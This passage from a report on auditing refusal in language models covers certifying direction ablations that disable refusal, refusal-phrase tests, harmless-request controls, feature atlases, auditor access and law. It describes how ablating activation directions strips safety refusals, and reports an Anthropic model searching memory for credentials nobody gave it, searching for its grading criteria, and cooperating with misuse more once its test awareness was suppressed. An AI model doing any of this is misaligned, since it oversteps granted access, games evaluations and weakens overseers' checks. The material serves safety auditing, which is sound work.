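| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.6% → 0.2% | 31 | 120 | 6.9% → 97.9% | 120 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8% → 0.5% | 35 | 192 | 0.9% → 98.0% | 328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.3% → 0.0% | 28 | 120 | 1.8% → 99.5% | 120 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 0.2% | 31 | 200 | 0.8% → 99.8% | 120 |

The ablation audits used roughly four to six times the minimum number of queries. Part of the excess comes from testing six candidates in batches of at least eight, because one batch for each candidate takes at least 48 queries. Not knowing which candidate works, or how well, also adds to the number needed for a certificate. The addition audit of the smallest model used many queries, which fits the theory, because a true rate of 94.5% is close to the threshold and requires at least 227 trials on average.

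The live queries were a small part of the total work. Each audit first needed 2,760 to 4,680 generated replies to screen the candidates and another 1,200 for the pilot. Because there were only 572 harmful requests and the model always picks the most likely next token, the team could also get the exact rate by testing the leading direction on every request. They did this afterwards, and the percentages in the table come from those tests. A certificate is more useful when there are too many requests to test them all.

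The ablation claim does not account for how often a model refused before ablation. SmolLM2 360M refused only 6.1% of harmful requests, so its non-refusal rate was already above 90%. The audit still certified an ablation direction for it after 120 queries, as it did for Qwen2.5 1.5B. SmolLM2 1.7B, which refused 47.9% before ablation, also passed after 120 queries. He et al. acknowledge that little can be learned from ablating these two SmolLM2 models.

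The certified claim concerns only the refusal rate after ablation, so a model that had already lost its refusals would also satisfy it. To certify that refusal depends on what was ablated, the auditor also has to certify that the unmodified model refuses. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, certifying a refusal rate above 50% would take at least 68 more trials on average. If each certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be up to 10%.

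### What the first twelve tokens can miss

The audit counted a reply as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained one of 23 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". After an ablation, every other reply counted as a success, even if it was nonsense, refused without using a listed phrase, or began to answer and then declined after the first 12 tokens. Arditi and colleagues used a similar phrase test, but they added a separate safety score because the phrases don't indicate whether a reply is coherent or harmful.

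Other studies use finer criteria. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has a language model grade replies by written rules. A reply that opens with "I must clarify" and then offers nothing of substance counts as a refusal there, and so does an answer to a harmful request that leaves out the usable details. *INSEP* (2026), which tests a defence against the removal of refusal directions, asks a language model separately whether the reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it directly attempts an answer. A different model scores harm. (Graders have their own problems, and Winninger warns that changing a grader's instructions can change its scores.)

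The choice of outcome can make a large difference to what tests can certify. Winninger counts only replies that contain harmful information. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating the difference in means raised the rate of such replies from 1% to 65%, whereas He and colleagues found that 99.8% of replies no longer contained an early refusal phrase. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different requests and chose their directions differently, and He and colleagues compressed the model's weights to four bits. But if 65% were the true rate of harmful replies, no number of trials could certify a rate above 90%, or even above 75%. Certifying a rate above 50% would take at least 66 trials on average.

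When a direction is added, the phrase test can also count a helpful reply as a refusal. In *sudoLLM* (2025), a study of models that answer differently depending on the user's permissions, string matching classified sympathetic medical advice as a refusal because the advice began by saying sorry about the user's discomfort. Such errors were probably rare for the unmodified models in the refusal audit, since at most 7.5% of their replies to harmless requests counted as refusals. But an added direction could make a model apologise before helping, and the audit would count that reply as a refusal.

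### One witness or every candidate

"Removing some direction stops refusal" is an *existential claim*, so finding one such direction proves it. "No other direction can disable refusal" and "the model refuses harmful requests in every category" are *universal claims*, and a single counterexample disproves either one.

He and colleagues measured the difference in effort using attention heads, which are easier to count than directions. They gave a model two prompts with different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and the same sentence with another country. They copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token from the second run into the first, and counted it as a success if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. The table gives the results for factual recall in Qwen2.5 3B, which has 576 heads.

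| Claim, at a success rate of 90% | Form | Candidates tested | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some set of at most three heads is enough | existential | up to 6 | 100 |
| No single head is enough | universal | 576 | 1,152 |
| No pair of heads is enough | universal | 165,600 | 331,456 |

The universal claims took about two queries per candidate because most candidates never succeeded. A head or pair that worked at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row with a probability of at most 1%, so two failures are enough to rule it out. Candidates near the threshold require far more queries, and the minimum number of queries for a universal claim is the sum of what all its candidates require.

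Universal claims need no correction for the number of candidates. If such a claim is false, at least one candidate violates it, and the auditor can assert the claim only by wrongly clearing that candidate. The probability of this is at most $\alpha$, no matter how many other candidates there are.

An existential claim does need a correction, because each extra candidate is another chance to get a lucky result. On six small language models, the team tested the usual practice of running every candidate on 100 prompts and trusting the best score. This produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. The certificate produced no such false claims in 3,600 audits.

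The correction can be small even when the number of possible candidates is enormous. If a search proposes candidates in sequence, the auditor can give the $j$-th one a weight of $1/(j(j+1))$ and count only evidence collected after the search proposed it. The first candidate then has weight 1/2, so by itself it needs evidence of 40 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The sixth needs 840 to 1, which takes only a little more than twice as many trials because evidence multiplies from one trial to the next. Some of the head claims covered up to $10^{26}$ possible sets, but the size of the correction depended on how early the search proposed one that worked.

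An auditor who wants to certify every category has no such shortcut. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, and the model refuses 98.6% of requests in 19 of them but none in the last. Its overall refusal rate is 93.7%, so the auditor could truthfully certify an average above 90%. If the last category were as good as the rest, certifying each of the 20 separately would take at least 20 × 48, or about 960, trials on average. An average can hide failures in categories such as the least-resourced languages that Ifebi and colleagues studied.

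### Why directions are harder to rule out than heads

A model has a finite number of heads, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Qwen2.5 3B has over 31 million sets of three heads. Directions in the residual stream form a continuum, so the auditor can't test them one by one even in principle. At a threshold of 90% and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is at least 1.3 trials for every candidate, including those that never work, so testing infinitely many candidates would take infinitely many trials.

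The auditor could avoid this by proving a limit on how much the refusal rate can change between nearby directions. Testing a finite grid of directions would then cover all the rest. But in a 4,096-dimensional space, the auditor would have to test more than $10^{1{,}200}$ directions to put every direction within 30° of a tested one. In a five-dimensional subspace, putting every direction within 10° of a tested one would take at least 2,900. That is feasible, but the resulting claim would cover only that subspace.

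The refusal audit avoids the difficulty by limiting its universal claim about directions to a finite list. For the two SmolLM2 models, He and colleagues certified that no candidate direction, when added, makes the model refuse half or more of the harmless requests. This took 1,404 queries for the smaller model's 155 candidates and 1,495 for the larger model's 115. The claim does not cover directions outside the list, such as one that gradient descent might find.

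An existential claim doesn't have this problem. The auditor can use any search, including gradient descent over the whole space, and then certify the direction it finds. So it is much easier to certify that someone can switch refusal off than that nobody can.

### How one sufficient direction fits with several

He and colleagues conclude that two hundred queries can "certify that [a model's refusals] depend on one direction". The certified claim is that *at least* one direction has the required effect, which remains true if five or infinitely many do. It is therefore consistent with the finding that refusal involves several directions, and would conflict only with a claim that no single direction is enough.

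Both findings can apply to the same model. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of several dimensions in Qwen2.5 1.5B, one of the five models in the audit. In the earlier example, where a model compares the sum of two coordinates with a threshold, every direction in the cone would pass the audit.

A model can also have a backup refusal signal even if ablating a single direction disables refusal. The two-signal model refuses if either signal exceeds 1, so it still refuses harmful requests after $a$ or $b$ alone is ablated. But ablating the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes its activation on those requests from $(2, 2)$ to $(0, 0)$, which removes both signals. The auditor would certify that ablating one direction disables refusal, and might wrongly infer that the model has no backup.

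This stops working if the signals vary separately. Suppose half of the harmful requests give $(6, 2)$ and the other half $(2, 6)$. Ablating the direction of one group removes both signals in that group but leaves a strong signal in the other. Ablating the diagonal leaves $(2, -2)$ and $(-2, 2)$, so the model still refuses everything. Ablating a single direction can stop no more than half of the refusals, although ablating both coordinates stops them all. Some larger models, in which ablating one direction has little effect but ablating several has a large one, may be organised similarly.

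The number of directions needed also depends on what counts as success. In Qwen2.5 7B, one direction was enough to remove almost all early refusal phrases in the audit. By Winninger's stricter measure, ablating one RFM direction produced harmful help on 77% of requests, and ablating five did so on 96%. The extra directions may therefore affect whether the model gives useful help with harmful requests after it has stopped refusing openly.

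*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to keep refusing after they lose individual directions. Several of the learned directions could induce refusal by themselves. When the researchers added them one at a time, five lowered compliance below 80%, and three of those lowered it below 10%. A variant of the training also produced several directions that could each induce refusal, but they didn't work independently. As the researchers removed them, the share of successful attacks rose steadily from 0% to 97%.

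If the training fully succeeded, the claim that removing one direction stops refusal would be false, and an audit would certify it at most 5% of the time. A missing certificate could mean that the training succeeded, or that the search missed a direction whose removal stops refusal.

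## How should an auditor combine the checks and word the result?

No single test covers the refusal signal, its backups and the model's use of the signal, so an auditor has to run several. Their order matters because later tests use the results of earlier ones. For example, an auditor needs to know some of the directions that refusal depends on before looking for lost backups.

| Step | Access the auditor needs | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
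|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its scope | The developer's documents, including the system prompt | A claim that shifts to fit the results | Anything outside the scope |
| 2. Test refusals by category and language | Permission to send prompts and read complete replies | A model that now answers some kind of harmful request | The loss of a backup |
| 3. Compare probes with a reference model | Both models' activations on the same prompts | A signal that has weakened or moved | Later layers that no longer use the signal |
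| 4. Test necessity | The ability to edit activations during a run | A probe direction that refusal doesn't depend on | Other directions that also control refusal |
| 5. Test for lost backups | The same, in both models | Refusal that fewer ablations now disable | Backups that the search didn't find |
| 6. Repeat after each change of weights | Every new version, and proof that the company deployed the version it submitted | Old results that no longer apply | Changes outside the weights, such as a new system prompt |

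In the first step, the auditor should also write down what would count as a failure, including the definition of a refusal, the number of directions to ablate and the largest acceptable drop from the reference model. Otherwise the auditor can easily choose whichever settings let the model pass after seeing the results. The auditor also has to ask whether a separate filter screens prompts or replies, because a request that the filter blocks is no evidence about the model's own refusals.

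### Harmless requests as a control

An auditor who sends only harmful requests can't distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses everything in an unfamiliar format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and added an opening sentence announcing the encoding. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

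| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused encoded harmful requests more often than the other three models did, but it refused encoded harmless requests just as often. Its *harm gap*, the difference between the two refusal rates, fell from 82 points to zero. Most of that drop came from the announcement. When the researchers put it in front of ordinary text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests and Qwen only 12%. An auditor who tests several languages or formats therefore needs harmless requests in each, because the harmful requests alone would have made Llama look the safest.

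Small differences between two versions of a model may be noise. When Zhang and colleagues reran the same models on the same prompts, between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts changed, even though the models always chose the most likely next token. Verdicts can change this way because grouping the prompts differently changes the rounding in the computation. An auditor can run the reference model several times to measure this variation before attributing a change to fine-tuning.

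Refusal rates can also be higher in a test than in ordinary use. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports suppressing internal representations linked to awareness of being tested in an earlier version of the model. This modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts.

### Comparing internals with a reference model

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the encoded requests still produced a harmfulness signal inside the models. They trained a probe on the plain requests and applied it to the encoded ones, and it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models. They later withdrew this result because the encoded requests were versions of the requests used to train the probe. A model that can decode the text has similar activations for both versions, so the probe could succeed by recognising individual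 requests. On requests it had not been trained on in either form, its AUROC was only 0.618 to 0.811.

A shuffled-label control did not catch the mistake. The same mistake may have inflated the old probes' scores in Lee and colleagues' study, so an auditor who applies an old probe to a fine-tuned model needs held-out prompts too.

Even a correct held-out score would not have shown that the refusal mechanism was intact, because the team's evidence for the probe was correlational. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen their refusal direction by intervening on the model. Zhang and colleagues give the lack of such interventional evidence as the main reason their paper reports behaviour and makes no claim about mechanism.

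A probe also covers only the signals that the auditor thought to look for. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, from July 2026, describes a broader comparison. An atlas is a dictionary of 65,536 features that a sparse autoencoder learns jointly from a panel of reference models. To add a new model, the auditor runs it and the panel on the same text and fits one linear map $D_\star$ from the panel's feature values $z_A$ to the new model's activations $h_\star$. Whatever the map can't reproduce is the residual:

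$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z_A$$

A second dictionary, trained only on the residual, then gives the auditor a list of features that the panel doesn't account for.

The study used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested the method on two of them, Mistral and Qwen, each time with an atlas built from the other four. The researchers trained three odd habits into each tested model, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six cases, the planted habit was the top-ranked feature of the residual dictionary, and intervening on that feature stopped the habit.

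This is encouraging but indirect evidence about refusal, because the planted habits were additions and an auditor of refusal is looking for something that has disappeared. The residual is also large, at 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's, so a feature can be in it just because the panel describes the model poorly. A backup mechanism that is inactive in ordinary runs would probably not show up in either dictionary, since both describe activations from those runs.

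### Effects that depend on strength and training stage

The fourth and fifth steps require interventions, including the silencing test described earlier. Anthropic's experiments show why an auditor should run them at several strengths. In one recorded session, Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. When researchers replayed the session while amplifying a feature associated with unsafe code, the model searched less often because it more often stopped and refused. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction also reduced the searching, but the model then continued its task by ordinary means.

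In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. An auditor who tested only one strength could therefore get the sign of the effect wrong.

Anthropic often saw a feature's causal effects change during post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This observation was about features linked to rule-breaking actions, not refusal probes, and Anthropic gave no figures for it. The researchers also found no clear relation between a feature's causal effect and how its activation level had shifted during training. If refusal directions behave similarly, a stable probe score does not show that an old ablation result still holds.

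That is the reason for the sixth step. It applies to the developer's own analyses too, since Anthropic carried out its white-box work on various early versions of Mythos Preview and cautions that the final version may behave differently. (In its later card for Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports interpretability analyses alongside behavioural tests.)

### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes a chat model for customer service, and the auditor uses the version before fine-tuning as the reference. The auditor tests both models on 400 harmful requests, from eight categories and in two languages, that were not used to train the probe or find directions. Both models refuse 97% of them, with similar rates in every category and language, and both refuse 3% of the matching harmless requests. The old probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on each model.

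The auditor then runs the same search for refusal directions in both models, with the same prompts and computing budget. For each number of directions, the auditor ablates the most effective set found in each model.

| Directions ablated | Reference model refuses | Fine-tuned model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 94% | 91% |
| 2 | 85% | 6% |
| 3 | 5% | 3% |

Ablating up to three unrelated directions that carry as much of the activation leaves both models refusing at least 95% of the requests, so general damage doesn't explain the result. Sampling error doesn't either, because the 79-point gap after two ablations has a margin of error of about four points.

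The fine-tuned model may have lost a backup, or the search may have found a better pair of directions in it than in the reference model. To test the second explanation, the auditor ablates the fine-tuned model's pair in the reference model, which still refuses 88% of the requests. This makes the second explanation less likely, but another pair might still disable refusal in the reference model.

Alternatively, the fine-tuned model may have the same mechanism with a smaller margin above the refusal threshold. Suppose a model refuses when four coordinates add up to more than 3. If each coordinate is 2 on harmful requests, the model keeps refusing until the auditor ablates three of them. If fine-tuning shrinks each coordinate to 1.2, ablating two is enough, because the remaining two add up to only 2.4. On harmless requests all four coordinates are 0, so a probe's AUROC stays the same.

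The auditor could defend this sentence:

> Each model refused 97% of 400 harmful requests within the agreed scope. Ablating the best two directions that the search found in each model reduced the refusal rate on the same requests to 6% in the fine-tuned model and 85% in the reference model.

This wording limits the comparison to one search, because the auditor would have to rule out every possible pair to say that the reference model needs three directions. "The refusal mechanism is intact" would hide the difference between the models, and "the model has lost a backup" would go beyond the evidence. To support the claim about a lost backup, the auditor would have to run the earlier test, ablating all the candidates except one, and find that fewer signals can still cause refusal alone.

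How much the result matters depends on who can change the model. Customers who only send prompts can't ablate anything, but people who download published weights can. The company may also plan further fine-tuning, which could remove refusal sooner in a model with a smaller safety margin. The auditor can test for this by fine-tuning copies of both models on the same harmful examples and counting how many it takes before each stops refusing.

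### What outside auditors can see in late 2026

Anyone with suitable hardware can carry out these steps on a model with published weights if a suitable reference version is also available. For other models, an outside auditor depends on the developer from the third step onwards.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to its own employees'. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic staff may talk to them as colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* instead describes these exceptions as grounds for removing material from METR's publications.

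The difference matters because an auditor needs to know some of the architecture, such as the number of layers, to design an ablation. Neither account makes clear whether METR can read or edit activations.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can receive model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code and training data. Goodfire's work is closest to the audit described here because its researchers will analyse model internals during training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level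 access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Access to a checkpoint doesn't always include access to its activations. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside testers had secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5. The tests it names, such as a virology benchmark, need only the model's outputs. Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control without deeper access.

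These arrangements are also voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The auditor has to report whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, and to assess its internal controls. The Act doesn't require any evidence from inside a model, and its audit clause doesn't mention activations, probes or ablations.

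The clause entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, although the company may insist that the auditor review them on its premises. These could include ablation results if the company's safety framework promised such tests, but the company decides what the framework promises. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore start helping with ordinary fraud or harassment without the company breaching its framework.

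In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Act as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

### Reasons to keep a simple probe

Few auditors will be able to run every step on every checkpoint, so a linear probe is useful between full audits. It needs only one pass over each prompt, while testing replies means generating them token by token (up to 512 tokens per reply in the study by Zhang and colleagues). The time saved is modest for small models, since the study's full set of tests took 20 to 75 minutes per model on a single GPU, but it grows with model size and the number of languages and checkpoints.

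Running a probe on prompts also avoids generating harmful text. A successful ablation test may produce working instructions for something dangerous, which the auditor then has to store securely and grade. For requests about biological weapons, avoiding this may matter more than saving compute.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview shows how a probe-like signal can give an early warning. During reinforcement learning, the company periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature linked to a concern such as deception or unsafe behaviour reached the top 1% of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and researchers read the most worrying ones. In one group, the model searched a file system for the criteria for grading its task. Anthropic never used the feature activations directly as a training signal, so it didn't train the model to satisfy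 the monitor.

An auditor could use a refusal probe in the same way, testing a checkpoint sooner if the probe's scores change. The threshold for a change needs to be set carefully, because false alarms add up with many probes. The ablations are still needed when the score stays the same, because the fine-tuned model's score in the hypothetical case also stayed the same.
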